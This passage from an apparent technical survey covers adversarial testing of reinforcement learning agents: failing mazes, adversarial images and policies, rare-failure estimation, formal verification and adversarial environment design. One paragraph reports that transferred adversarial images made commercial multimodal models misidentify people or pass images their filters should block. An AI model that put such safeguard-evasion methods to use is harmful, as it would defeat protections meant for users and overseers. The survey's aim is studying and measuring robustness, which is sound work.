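| What a person notices | Usually nothing | A different maze, sometimes a very easy one |
| Why a right answer exists | The change should be too small to alter the label | A path leads to the goal |
| Use of gradients | Usual, on the model itself or on a substitute | None |
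| What goes wrong | One decision | A whole episode |
| Transfer | Common, at rates that depend on the attack and the model | Found between agents, including some with very different architectures |
| Without an attacker | Practically impossible | Possible wherever such a layout occurs |

The image attack and the maze search both look for a worst case. The attack maximises L(u + d, y) over small changes d to one image u, whereas the maze search minimises J(x) over the whole set X of allowed mazes and may end far from the maze where it began. Robust accuracy therefore averages the results of many local searches, while a claim about the worst maze covers every maze in X.

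A closer counterpart to robust accuracy would be the share of random mazes in which an agent still succeeds after the worst possible change to one or two walls. A 5 by 5 grid has 40 inner borders, so there are 40 + 780 = 820 such changes, and a tester could try them all. Trying every allowed change is not feasible for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, each of which can take up to 17 values within the 8/255 limit, so the number of allowed images has about 3,780 digits.

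Altering one wall may not be a small change. It changes only a single line on a plan of the maze, but an agent standing in front of the wall may see a completely different picture. In vision, the limit ε on the size of a change matters mainly because it is a proxy for the correct answer staying the same.

The CIFAR-10 test is an imperfect stand-in. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. One picture of a horse, for example, had changed so much that people disagreed with its label. People would therefore score only about 90% on this test, close to the level at which the predicted curves flatten out. The human study was small, but it suggests that flaws in the test explain part of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10.

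A program can check exactly whether a maze has a path to the goal. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* argues more generally that a simulator supplies the right answer, whereas a person may have to judge what an image shows once it can be changed by more than a tiny amount. Mazes are therefore a cleaner test than adversarial images in this respect. However, the path check proves only that the goal can be reached, not that the maze is easy.

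Searching for failing mazes also takes far more computation than attacking images. An image attacker can use one gradient calculation to find which way to change every pixel value, and an ordinary classifier gives the same answer each time, so a single run shows whether the attack has worked. Image researchers can therefore attack every picture in a large test set and report the success rate, while a maze search may need thousands of noisy episodes to produce one failing maze.

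A classifier has failed once it assigns a wrong label, whereas an agent that takes a wrong turn loses a few seconds and still has thousands of steps in which to recover. A maze in which an agent nearly always fails is therefore better evidence of a habit than a single mislabelled picture is.

The biggest difference between these failures and adversarial images is that these failures can arise by chance. In the example with 150,528 numbers, the attacker's shift is nearly 400 times the typical shift from random noise, so a dusty lens or bad cable will never produce it. A nearly empty room can occur without an attacker if a builder or a generator happens to leave out the walls.

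### Explanations of adversarial images, tried on mazes

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) notes that no explanation of why adversarial images exist has won wide acceptance after nearly a decade of intensive work. Each of the main candidate explanations leads to some prediction about mazes.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial images to linearity. Designers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, and in a nearly linear network many tiny changes add up, as in the sum above. This explanation doesn't fit the navigation failures well. A small maze has only a few dozen walls, and the agents still failed when many of them were removed, so there aren't many tiny effects to add up.

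Another part of the linear account fits these failures better, namely that nearly linear networks also give confident answers to inputs unlike anything in their training. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a digit classifier, it assigned more than 50% confidence to some digit for 98.35% of the noise images, and its confidence in those cases averaged 92.8%. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose confidence falls with distance from the examples it has learned, does not have this problem with noise, although it is worse at recognising ordinary images.

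An agent in a nearly empty room may likewise strongly prefer one action even though the view is unfamiliar. A tester could check this by reading the policy's action probabilities each time the agent passes the doorway it should enter. If the policy gives the wrong action a probability near 1, overconfidence is part of the problem. If the probabilities are nearly even, the agent would eventually go through the doorway by chance, so the failure must have another cause.

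Ilyas and colleagues (2019) offer the explanation of adversarial images that comes closest to the maze failures. According to the essay *ironing out the squiggles*, they argue that adversarial examples arise from features that help to predict the label but don't survive small changes to the pixels. Suppose that in the training photographs the shape of the ears identifies a cat 90% of the time and a faint texture, invisible to people, identifies it 97% of the time. Training that rewards only correct labels will favour the texture, even if changing pixel values by 1/255 is enough to erase it.

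Following walls would be the same sort of shortcut, since it works in every maze without loops but can fail when a wall has one extra gap. Under both accounts, the weakness comes from what the training data reward, and separately trained networks should share it. For mazes, a scripted wall follower provides a simple test. If it reaches the goal in nearly all of the generator's mazes, training did little to favor a better strategy.

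The match isn't perfect, though. Anyone who watches a wall follower circle a room can see the layout change and how it defeats the agent, but nobody can look at the altered sloth and see why it should be a race car. The direct evidence for fragile features in trained agents also concerns pixels. Korkmaz took the constant push towards one action in Atari games as support for such features, but that is little evidence of how an agent responds to a different arrangement of walls.

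Newer work examines superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This causes interference, meaning that a change to one feature also affects others. Suppose 50 unrelated features each overlap by 0.1 with the feature that means "cat". An attacker who shifts each of them by 0.2 moves the reading for "cat" by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, even though none of those features has to do with cats. This would explain why adversarial changes look like noise to people.

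*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, although networks can be vulnerable without it. It also suggests that attacks transfer between networks because correlations in the data constrain how features overlap, so networks trained on similar data have similar weak points. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this with the work of Ilyas and colleagues. Networks trained on attacked images drop fragile features, so they have fewer features to represent and those features overlap less. The dropped features had interfered with others more, on average, than the ones the networks kept.

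Navigation agents are neural networks too and may well have overlapping features. But a program that can only move walls can't finely control the network's input, so it can hardly exploit interference between 50 features at once. This makes superposition a weak explanation for the failure in the nearly empty maze, although it is a serious candidate for explaining the sloth image.

### What transfer between image models shows

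Adversarial images do not seem to be accidents of one network's weights, because averaging several networks does little to prevent the errors. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve networks trained from different random seeds. The combined classifier had an error rate of 91.1% on images built to fool all twelve networks and 87.9% on images built to fool only one of them.

Different kinds of model also often agree on the wrong answer. Among handwritten digits that both a deep network and a simple linear classifier got wrong, the linear classifier gave the same wrong answer as the deep network 84.6% of the time. Guessing at random among the nine wrong digits would match about 11% of the time. For an RBF network, which is far less linear, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer, though not the only one.

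Such images also transfer to large commercial models. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports tests on three multimodal models, which take both images and text. Its strongest attack misled GPT-4o on about 50% of the images when the model was asked whether the image showed the true object, and on about 67% when it was asked what the main object was. For Claude 3.5, the rates were 59% and 79%. The choice of question can therefore change the measured rate by 20 percentage points.

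Those models date from 2024, but newer ones are vulnerable too. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD against a set of publicly available CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with text. They then showed the altered images to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2, without knowing their weights or architecture. In hundreds of attempts to make a model mistake one person for another or let through an image its filters should block, the success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

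According to Zhang and colleagues, images that make a model misperceive something transfer consistently between models, but images meant to make it break its rules do not. They attribute this to the first kind targeting low-level perception, which models with different architectures share.

Mazes and adversarial images may transfer between networks for different reasons, since transfer shows only that the networks share something. Image models may share low-level perception, or the features that are useful on their training data. Maze agents may have trained on mazes from the same generator, which never made a loop. Transfer has also been shown more widely for images, from public models to commercial ones built by other companies, while the maze result covers agents for a single task.

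### Small changes to what an agent sees

Some attacks on agents fall between the two cases. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues altered the images an agent received from a game without changing the game itself. The method is the same as for a classifier, except that the agent's preferred action replaces the correct label and the attacker computes a new change for every frame.

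Performance dropped significantly across games and training algorithms, although agents trained with A3C seemed more resistant than deep Q-networks. The changes are tiny and come from gradients, as with images, but the harm builds up over an episode, as with mazes. It is unusually certain that the agent could still succeed, because the game itself hasn't changed and the same scores remain possible.

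For a robot, adversarial images are a security problem, since an attacker has to alter the image between the camera and the network. The maze failures are a separate problem. A scripted wall follower that senses walls directly has no pixels to attack, yet it circles an empty room forever. A tester who showed that an agent withstands every image change up to 8/255 still wouldn't know whether it can cross that room.

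### Opponents that win by behaving strangely

An opponent's behaviour can also make a trained agent fail. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave et al., 2019) trained one agent to defeat another in simulated two-player games. The victim's weights stayed fixed while the adversary learned, by ordinary reinforcement learning, which behaviour made the victim lose. Training the adversary took less than 3% of the timesteps used to train the victim. The 2023 attack on the Go program KataGo followed the same idea.

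The adversary can affect the victim's observations only by moving its own body, so everything the victim sees could occur in a normal match. AIhub's *physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) contrasts this with the unrealistic images in most earlier work on adversarial examples. The victims did well against a range of normal opponents and against opponents that moved at random, but extremely badly against the adversary. The adversaries didn't look like challenging opponents to humans, so a tester would have had trouble inventing them by hand.

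Of the attacks in this section, this one is the most similar to the maze search. Both leave the tested agent unchanged, use only the outcome, and find an opponent or maze that looks easy. Both results also bound the agent's worst case. If an adversary wins 80% of its matches, the victim can lose at least that often, and if an agent fails in a maze, its score in its worst maze can be no higher than its score in that one.

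The main difference is that an opponent can watch where the victim is going and exploit each mistake as it happens, while a maze stays fixed throughout the episode. An opponent that wins may therefore have found a single weak moment, but a maze must cause failure wherever the agent goes.

### Adversarial examples that are not small changes

As *Adversarial Policies* recounts, Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that real attackers needn't keep to the small limit on d, because they can build an entirely new image or look for natural images that the model already gets wrong. Uesato, who also co-wrote the maze study, argued with colleagues that same year that the limit is only a convenient local approximation to the true worst case.

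At the workshop session on robustness where Ruderman presented the mazes, Ian Goodfellow urged researchers to consider threats beyond small changes to a given input, Krakovna reports. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* had already moved in that direction by looking for failures among starting conditions from the agent's own training distribution, which earlier attacks on agents' observations did not do.

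Small changes still matter when a person and a model look at the same picture. Zhang and colleagues base their argument on cases like someone asking a chatbot about a photograph, where a visible alteration would reveal the attack. They note that in other settings a sticker or an unusual input often works as well. Nobody compares a maze agent's maze with an unaltered original, so limiting the number of changed walls would not help hide the change.

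On this wider view, failing mazes are adversarial examples. Their closest counterpart in vision is an ordinary photograph that a classifier gets wrong, rather than the altered sloth. For example, a classifier that has seen cows only on grass might label a cow on a beach as a boat. Nobody has tampered with the picture, a child could name the animal, and the training photographs explain the mistake. A search for such pictures would be the vision equivalent of Ruderman and colleagues' search for failing mazes.

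The analogy with the sloth image is most misleading when people apply defences designed for images to mazes. For a small image change, the allowed inputs form a simple box around the original picture. Kohli and colleagues describe a method that passes this box through the network layer by layer and calculates limits on the output. If the correct label scores highest everywhere within those limits, no attack inside the box can succeed. The allowed mazes don't form such a box because they are separate layouts. Each layout leads to thousands of different views depending on where the agent goes, and a proof about tiny changes to any one of those views would not cover changes to the walls.

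## How often failures occur, and what it means when a search finds none

A failing maze proves that an agent can fail but not how often it will. The failure rate over everything the maze generator produces is

p = Σ P(x) f(x), summed over all x,

and a single maze adds only P(x) f(x) to this sum, which is close to nothing when the generator can produce billions of layouts. What counts is the combined probability of all the mazes that defeat the agent. A derivative-free search gives no estimate of it, because the search leaves the generator's usual output behind on its way to worse and worse mazes.

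Random testing can estimate the failure rate p, but slowly. A tester who runs n random episodes sees about np failures, and the typical relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np). Reducing this error to 10% requires about 100 failures, or about 1,000,000 episodes at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A tester who knew in advance which settings were risky could skip most of those episodes. A network could learn to predict this, but it would need examples of failures, and a good agent rarely fails. One agent in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet, was trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes and then fell about once in 110,000.

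The researchers got their examples from the agent's own past, since it had failed far more often earlier in training. Their method works as follows:

1. During training, record each episode's setting, the stage of training, the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, and whether the agent failed. Leave out the earliest episodes, when it failed very frequently.
2. Train a second network to predict failure from the setting, the stage and the noise.
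3. Enter the values that describe the finished agent. The output, g(x), is then an estimate of its failure probability f(x).
4. Draw a large batch of settings from the ordinary distribution and run the agent only in the one with the highest g(x). Repeat with new batches until it fails.

The batches held 1,000 settings for a driving agent and 10,000 for the humanoid. The predictor only has to rank the settings correctly. If g(x) is ten times too high everywhere, the same setting still ranks first.

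The table gives the results for these agents, which date from 2018. The numbers of episodes needed to find a failure are medians over five agents per task.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| What varies between episodes | Shape of the track | Starting pose |
| What counts as a failure | Hitting a wall | Falling |
| Episodes to find a failure: random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure: with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
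| Time to find a failure: random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to find a failure: with the predictor, including its training | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate: random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate: with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

A simpler method is to rerun the settings in which the agent failed during training, starting with the most recent. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure. It found no failure for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle those poses, though it could still fall from others.

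The last two rows show how many episodes it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. The predictor reduced that number by a factor of 14 in driving and 34 for the humanoid, compared with factors of 198 and 3,100 for finding a first failure. The predictor helps less with estimation because an estimate has to account for every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one it finds.

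Even rough estimates are useful for choosing between agents. The researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. In random testing, 36 never fell, so the test couldn't rank them. Using the predictor, the researchers chose a version over three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability had not risen steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

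### Correcting for the choice of tests

If a tester deliberately picks risky settings, the share of failed tests will be much higher than the agent's real failure rate. Importance sampling corrects for this. Let Q(x) be the probability that the tester picks setting x, and let cᵢ be 1 if the agent fails in test i and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate from n tests is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) cᵢ, with w(x) = P(x) / Q(x).

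A failure in a setting that the tester picks 50 times as often as it would normally come up counts for only a fiftieth. The expected value of each term is

Σ Q(x) · (P(x) / Q(x)) · f(x) = Σ P(x) f(x) = p,

so the estimate is unbiased, which means that it is right on average. This holds only if Q(x) is above zero wherever P(x) f(x) is. In other words, the tester must have some chance of picking every setting that can occur and in which the agent can fail. As long as that is true, a bad predictor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

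The estimate is least noisy when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x). The square root arises because outcomes are partly random. A setting in which the agent fails 1% of the time gets a tenth as many tests as an equally common one in which it always fails, rather than a hundredth. Each of its rare failures carries a larger weight, so too few tests would make the estimate erratic.

The tester doesn't know f(x) and uses the predicted risk g(x) instead. The program draws a setting from the ordinary generator, runs it with probability √g(x), and otherwise draws another. The weight is then Z/√g(x), where Z is the average of √g(x) over many random settings. If Z is 0.02 and a maze has a predicted risk of 0.04, the program runs that maze with probability √0.04 = 0.2, and a failure there has a weight of 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. The tester doesn't need a formula for P(x), which is convenient because a maze generator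 produces samples but rarely comes with a table of probabilities.

An invented example shows how much this can save. Suppose that all of an agent's failures fall within a known group of settings, that the agent always fails there, and that the group makes up 1 in 10,000 settings. The tester tosses a coin before each test and picks from the group on heads and from all other settings on tails. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 53 of 100 tests land in the group, the estimate is

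0.53 × 0.0002 = 0.000106,

or 1.06 in 10,000. The only source of error is the number of heads, which varies by about 10%, so 100 tests achieve what takes random testing 1,000,000. The example is idealised, of course. A tester who knew all this about the group would know the failure rate without running anything.

### When the predictor misses a kind of failure

Now suppose the agent also always fails in a second group of settings, which is as common as the first but which the predictor rates as harmless. The true failure rate is then 2 in 10,000. The other half of the tests is spread across this second group and all the harmless settings, so each test has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of landing in the second group, and a failure there has a weight of 2.

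In 99.5% of such experiments, none of the 100 tests comes from the second group. The tester then reports about 1 in 10,000, half the true rate, and the error estimated from the data is only 10%. In the other 0.5%, one failure adds 2/100 to the estimate, raising it to about 2%, a hundred times the true rate. The estimates average to the true rate over many experiments, but no single estimate is close to it. Reducing the actual error to 10% would take about 500,000 tests, as many as random testing needs at this failure rate. If the tester never picked from the second group, the estimate would settle at 1 in 10,000 however many tests were run.

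*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates how often a language model fails on a given prompt, calls this problem under-coverage. The method may find many more failures than random testing does and still produce a useless estimate of how common they are.

A common safeguard is to mix ordinary random tests into the selection. If they make up a share ε of all tests, no weight can exceed 1/ε. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses such a mixture to measure rare errors in language models, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses one to certify a limit on how often a system fails from a given set of starting states. The estimate can still be wrong when the weights are limited, as it was in the example above, where no weight was much larger than 2. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling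 for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, warn that an estimator with finite variance can still be unstable when the number of tests is fixed.

In the driving and humanoid tasks, the predictor seems to have covered the failures well. The researchers checked its estimates against 5 million random episodes in driving and 20 million for the humanoid. If the predictor had badly neglected some kind of failure, the estimates would have varied widely, and they did not. It helps that a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk, which is safer than underestimating it, and that the humanoid version gave higher risks to poses unlike any in its records. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* also suggests running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random estimate if the random tests find several failures. At worst, this doubles the number of tests.

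The method depends on the finished agent failing in ways related to its earlier failures, and there is some evidence against this. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mapped the inputs that made a simple grid-world agent choose a dangerous move, at several points late in its training. The dangerous regions moved considerably between maps, even though the agent's performance hardly changed. These regions were tiny, so the larger patterns that a predictor relies on may be more stable, but a predictor could easily miss failures that appear only at the end of training. For mazes, Bhatt and colleagues' network also predicted an agent's performance poorly from the layout alone.

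Guided testing has since been used on real robots, where saving episodes matters most. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) used a learned risk score to choose tests for a simulated four-legged robot that failed in about 3.6 of 10,000 episodes. At that rate, random testing would have needed about 280,000 episodes to produce 100 failures. They also ran 50 weighted trials with a physical robot arm that had to pick up a banana, and estimated a failure rate of 11.15% for the original policy. This estimate is rough because the weights were so uneven that, by the usual formula (ΣW)²/ΣW², the 50 trials were equivalent to only about 12 equally weighted ones. The same risk score also guided the robot's training, so any kind of failure the score misses could be absent from both the training and the tests.

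### What an empty search is worth

When random tests find no failures, the tester can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If each episode fails with probability p, the chance of n episodes in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. After 3,000 random episodes without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

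A directed search that finds no failures doesn't support such a statement, because its settings aren't a random sample from P. A local search might try a thousand mazes that differ by a wall or two and all pose the same easy problem. Finding no failures is evidence of safety only to the extent that the search would have found one if it existed, and testers rarely know how likely that was.

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained 780 small networks to steer a wheeled robot. They then checked whether each network could make the robot drive into an obstacle ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right. They checked all 2,340 combinations of network and obstacle position twice, first with a gradient-based search for a dangerous input and then with a solver that either finds such an input or proves that none exists.

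The solver found a violation in 2,126 cases, and the search found one in 1,421. The search found none in the remaining 919 cases, but 705 of those (77%) contained a violation. Before any search, a randomly chosen case had a 91% chance of containing a violation, so a search that found none lowered that chance only to 77%.

This search was fairly weak, since it started from a single point in the middle of the allowed inputs and took 40 steps. Restarting from other points would probably have found more violations. Its success also depended on the training method. It found 88% of the violations in networks trained with Reinforce, a basic policy-gradient method, but only 53% in those trained with a form of deep Q-learning. A tester who had measured the search only on the first group would have overestimated the share of violations it could find in the second.

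Maze testers could do something similar by first running their search on agents with known flaws, such as agents trained only in mazes without loops. If the search misses the flaw in half of those agents, finding no failures in a new agent means little. If it finds the flaw every time, an empty result for a new agent is better evidence, though only about flaws of that kind.

### Checking every input at once

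The solver Amir and colleagues used performs formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. The user specifies a range for each input and an output that should never occur. To check for collisions straight ahead, for example, the front sensor may show any distance up to 18.5 cm, the other sensors show free space, and the forbidden output is "forward". The solver returns either an input that produces the forbidden output or a proof that there is none. Kohli and colleagues point out that no amount of testing can provide such a guarantee.

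One way to build a proof is to follow ranges of numbers through the network, as with the image classifiers described earlier, but the ranges grow too wide. Suppose that an input x lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each pass on x unchanged, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0. But a calculation that keeps only the range of each neuron treats the two values as if they could differ, so it gives a range of −1 to 1. Cutting the input range into ten equal pieces and treating each separately narrows this to between −0.1 and 0.1.

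Doing the same with nine inputs, as many as Amir and colleagues' robot has, would give 10⁹ boxes to check. Practical tools place the cuts more cleverly, but the problem is NP-hard, and *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) notes that the worst-case effort of exact methods grows exponentially with network size. Faster methods accept looser limits. Their proofs are valid, but they may fail to prove a requirement that the network meets.

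Amir and colleagues used very small networks, with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. The inputs were seven distance readings and the direction and distance of the target. The robot had no map and could move forward or turn 30 degrees left or right. Besides the three kinds of collision, they checked for three kinds of endless loop, in which the robot has a free direction but alternates between left and right turns forever or keeps spinning one way.

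All 780 networks had succeeded in at least 96% of their training episodes, but 752 could cause at least one kind of collision, and 778 violated at least one of the six requirements. The researchers reproduced such failures on a physical robot. The loops resemble the failures of the maze agents that fail almost every time, but these loops are proven to continue forever. The network has no memory and always chooses the same action for the same input, so once the robot returns to its starting position, it will repeat the loop.

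Some of the sensor readings the solver finds may hardly ever occur in a real room, so these figures don't mean that the robots often crashed.

Of the two networks that passed, one would move forward with an obstacle slightly more than 0.42 metres ahead. The other never moved forward with less than 0.88 metres of space, so it could fail to reach a target close to an obstacle. A proof covers only the requirement as the user wrote it. Amir and colleagues counted a collision only if "forward" beat the other actions by a set margin, so a network that passed might still move forward into an obstacle if "forward" won by less than that.

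Solving time rose steeply with the number of consecutive decisions in a question. Questions about a single decision usually took seconds, those about two decisions took minutes, and those about a full circle of twelve turns took hours. The solver did not finish 9.6% of all questions within the 12-hour limit, and all of these were about a full circle.

### How much of the input space is unsafe

A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a network with one dangerous input in a billion from one that is dangerous half the time. Corsi and colleagues therefore measured the adversarial rate, the percentage of allowed inputs that lead to a forbidden action. Their program divides the input space into boxes until it can prove most of them entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the sizes of the unsafe ones. Measuring this rate is even harder than finding a single bad input. A faster, approximate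 method works well when the rate is high but poorly when it is below about 1%.

In the grid world, agents that never collided in 500 test episodes, with roughly 120,000 actions each, still had adversarial rates of 0.05% to 0.09%. When the researchers started the agents near the unsafe inputs, they collided in about 1% to 2% of cases. They got a clearer result for a robot navigating without a map:

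| Measure, for five agents that differ in their random seed | Range |
|---|---|
| Collisions in ordinary tests | 1–2% |
| Adversarial rate | 0.8–2.8% |
| Collisions when starting near the agent's own unsafe inputs | 17–23% |
| Collisions when starting near the first agent's unsafe inputs (the other four agents) | 1–3% |

As the last row shows, these unsafe inputs were specific to one set of weights, unlike the mazes in which Ruderman and colleagues' agents failed. This may be because small pockets of unsafe inputs depend on details of the weights, whereas a maze causes failure through behavior that many agents share. A tester therefore can't reuse one agent's map of unsafe inputs for another.

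The adversarial rate gives every allowed input the same weight, so it is not a failure rate. A robot that meets some sensor readings thousands of times a day and others never could crash much more or much less often than its adversarial rate suggests. To calculate the failure rate, a tester would have to weight each unsafe region by how often the robot enters it, which again requires estimating P.

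### From single decisions to whole episodes

Most verification tools check one decision at a time, and only three of those that Marzari and colleagues compare reason about several steps in a row. A policy can pass every single-step check and still fail, because small errors add up and each action changes what the agent sees next. Methods that track the robot and its surroundings over time have to widen their bounds at every step, so the bounds become less informative further into the future.

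In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that single-step results can differ greatly from results over a whole run. A run passes through many states, and one bad state is enough for a collision. For each of many states, they calculated all the actions a policy might take if its sensor readings were slightly off, and checked whether these stayed within a safety margin. Their own method did best, with 99.1% of states verified as safe and collisions in 1.7% of runs. Among the others, a policy trained without any safety constraint had more states verified as safe than a policy called RCPO (98.4% against 97.4%), but collided in more runs (15% against 4%).

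The maze agents would be much harder to verify than any of these robots. Their input is a colour image instead of a few distances, their memory carries over from step to step, and "reaches the goal before time runs out" depends on thousands of decisions. A proof would also have to cover the game engine that turns walls into images. Because the agents choose their actions partly at random, they have some chance of failing in almost any maze, so the requirement would have to limit f(x) rather than rule out failure.

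## Training agents on the failures that are found

The obvious remedy for a maze in which an agent fails is to add it to the training set. Ruderman and colleagues hoped that finding failures automatically would help developers build more general and robust agents, and a search supplies mazes that the ordinary generator almost never produces. Training on these mazes may correct the behavior that causes the failures, or the agent may just memorize the new mazes.

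### Adding failures to the training set

Everett and colleagues tried a version of this remedy on their racing game in *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They collected tracks on which agents crashed in more than half of all episodes, most of which had at least one sharp corner, and trained new agents only on those tracks. The crash rate fell from 0.11 to 0.04. The new agents also drove more slowly, which lowered their reward by 5%. That would be a good trade for a real car, but it means that part of the drop in crashes may come from general caution rather than greater skill at corners.

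Everett and colleagues' second experiment shows that changing the training worlds can improve behaviour without teaching the agent to cope with the difficult case, in which neighbours are within its range. In the harvest game, one of the four agents could fire a beam that temporarily removed the others. The researchers trained new agents only in worlds where nobody had been hit, which tended to be worlds with walls around the armed agent. Conflict, the average number of steps that agents spent out of the game, fell from 0.51 to 0.05. The armed agent had never learned that firing was to its advantage, but it also hadn't learned to share with neighbours within range.

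Memorisation is the main risk with mazes. If a search yields 100 failing mazes and 1% of 10 million training episodes take place in them, the agent plays each one 1,000 times. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents that memorised 1,000 small mazes almost without error even when there was no rule to learn, so a high score in the 100 added mazes would prove little. A tester also needs failing mazes that were found in separate searches and never used in training. If the retrained agent succeeds in 95% of episodes in the added mazes but only 30% in the others, it has mostly memorised the added ones. If it also reaches 90% in the others, it has probably lost the habit that made it fail.

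Retraining on a few well-chosen mazes may be enough to change an agent's learned behaviour. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) examines networks that receive a picture of a whole maze and have to mark a shortest path. Networks trained only on mazes without loops did not generalise to mazes with loops. Retraining them with loops in even a tiny fraction of the mazes greatly improved their performance. The researchers suspect that the retrained networks had learned a different algorithm, one that also works in mazes with loops, but they could not identify it. One would hope that retraining has the same effect on a maze agent that follows walls.

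*Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata* (2023) describes a similar success with mazes that changed during training. Whenever the network's error fell below a threshold, a program altered some of the mazes, recomputed their solutions, and replaced the easiest mazes in the training set with the hardest new ones. The network generalised better, and the pathfinding examples became about 2.5 times as complex.

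Both kinds of network learn from correct answers, but a reinforcement learning agent has to reach the goal by itself before it receives a reward. In a maze where it fails in 98% of episodes, it gets that reward about once in 50 attempts. If it never reaches the goal and the critic has learned to predict a return of zero, the prediction matches the return and the weights don't change. The agent can therefore learn least from the mazes where it fails most often.

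Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, train the agent in two stages. They first tune it by supervised learning, to avoid catastrophic failure, and then train it by reinforcement learning against an adversary that alters the environment. For mazes, there may be a method that takes less work. A local search finds easier mazes before it reaches one where the agent almost always fails, and a developer could save those and train the agent on them in order of difficulty.

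### Why the lowest score is a poor target

An agent's weaknesses change as it learns, so a fixed set of failing mazes soon goes out of date. The natural next step is to run the search throughout training, with a program, here called the designer, that keeps supplying mazes in which the current agent does badly. If J(x; π) is the expected score of policy π in maze x, the simplest objective is

max over π of (min over x in X of J(x; π)).

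Researchers call this minimax training. The designer looks for the lowest score, and the agent learns to raise it.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that a designer rewarded when the agent fails has an incentive to build unsolvable mazes. Every policy scores zero in an unsolvable maze, so the agent learns nothing and the designer can't increase its reward by building a different one.

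Their alternative is minimax regret, which makes the agent's largest regret as small as possible:

min over π of (max over x in X of [J*(x) − J(x; π)]).

The difference shows in an invented case with three mazes, where the agent scores 1 for reaching the goal in time and 0 otherwise.

| Maze | Best possible score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible: a wall seals off the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
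| Easy | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A designer that minimises the agent's score always selects the impossible maze, whereas one that maximises regret first selects the hard maze. Once the agent's score there reaches 0.88, its regret is only 0.02, and the designer switches to the easy maze. Random selection would devote a third of training to each maze, including the impossible one, from which the agent learns nothing.

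Checking for a path to the goal rules out impossible mazes, but a designer that minimises the agent's score can still choose mazes that leave the agent little room to improve. For example, a maze might be so long that even the best explorer reaches the goal in time in only 10% of episodes. If the agent succeeds in 8%, its score is 0.08, and the designer would choose this maze over any with a higher score, although the agent could improve by at most 0.02.

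Dennis and colleagues trace these choices to older rules for making decisions under ignorance. Choosing environments at random corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, choosing those with the lowest score to Wald's maximin rule, and choosing those with the highest regret to Savage's minimax regret rule. They also prove that, under certain conditions, minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. One condition is that such a policy exists, and the others concern the rewards. Suppose, for example, that every success earns between 8 and 10 points and every failure between 0 and 2. A policy that succeeds in every solvable maze has a regret of at most 2, since it can lose points only by being slow. A policy that fails in even one solvable maze has a regret of at least 6 there, so minimax regret selects the first policy.

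The guarantee depends on the gap between the rewards for success and failure. If a fast success earns 1, a slow one 0.1 and a failure 0, the regret for arriving late can reach 0.9, while the regret for failing in a maze that only allows a slow success is 0.1. Minimising the largest regret could then produce an agent that fails in some solvable mazes in order to be faster in others.

### A second agent as the yardstick

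To calculate regret, a designer needs J*(x), which is unknown in most tasks of interest. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second learning agent. Their method, PAIRED (protagonist antagonist induced regret environment design), trains three networks together:

1. The designer builds a maze.
2. The protagonist, which is the agent that the developer wants to train, plays several episodes in it, and so does the antagonist.
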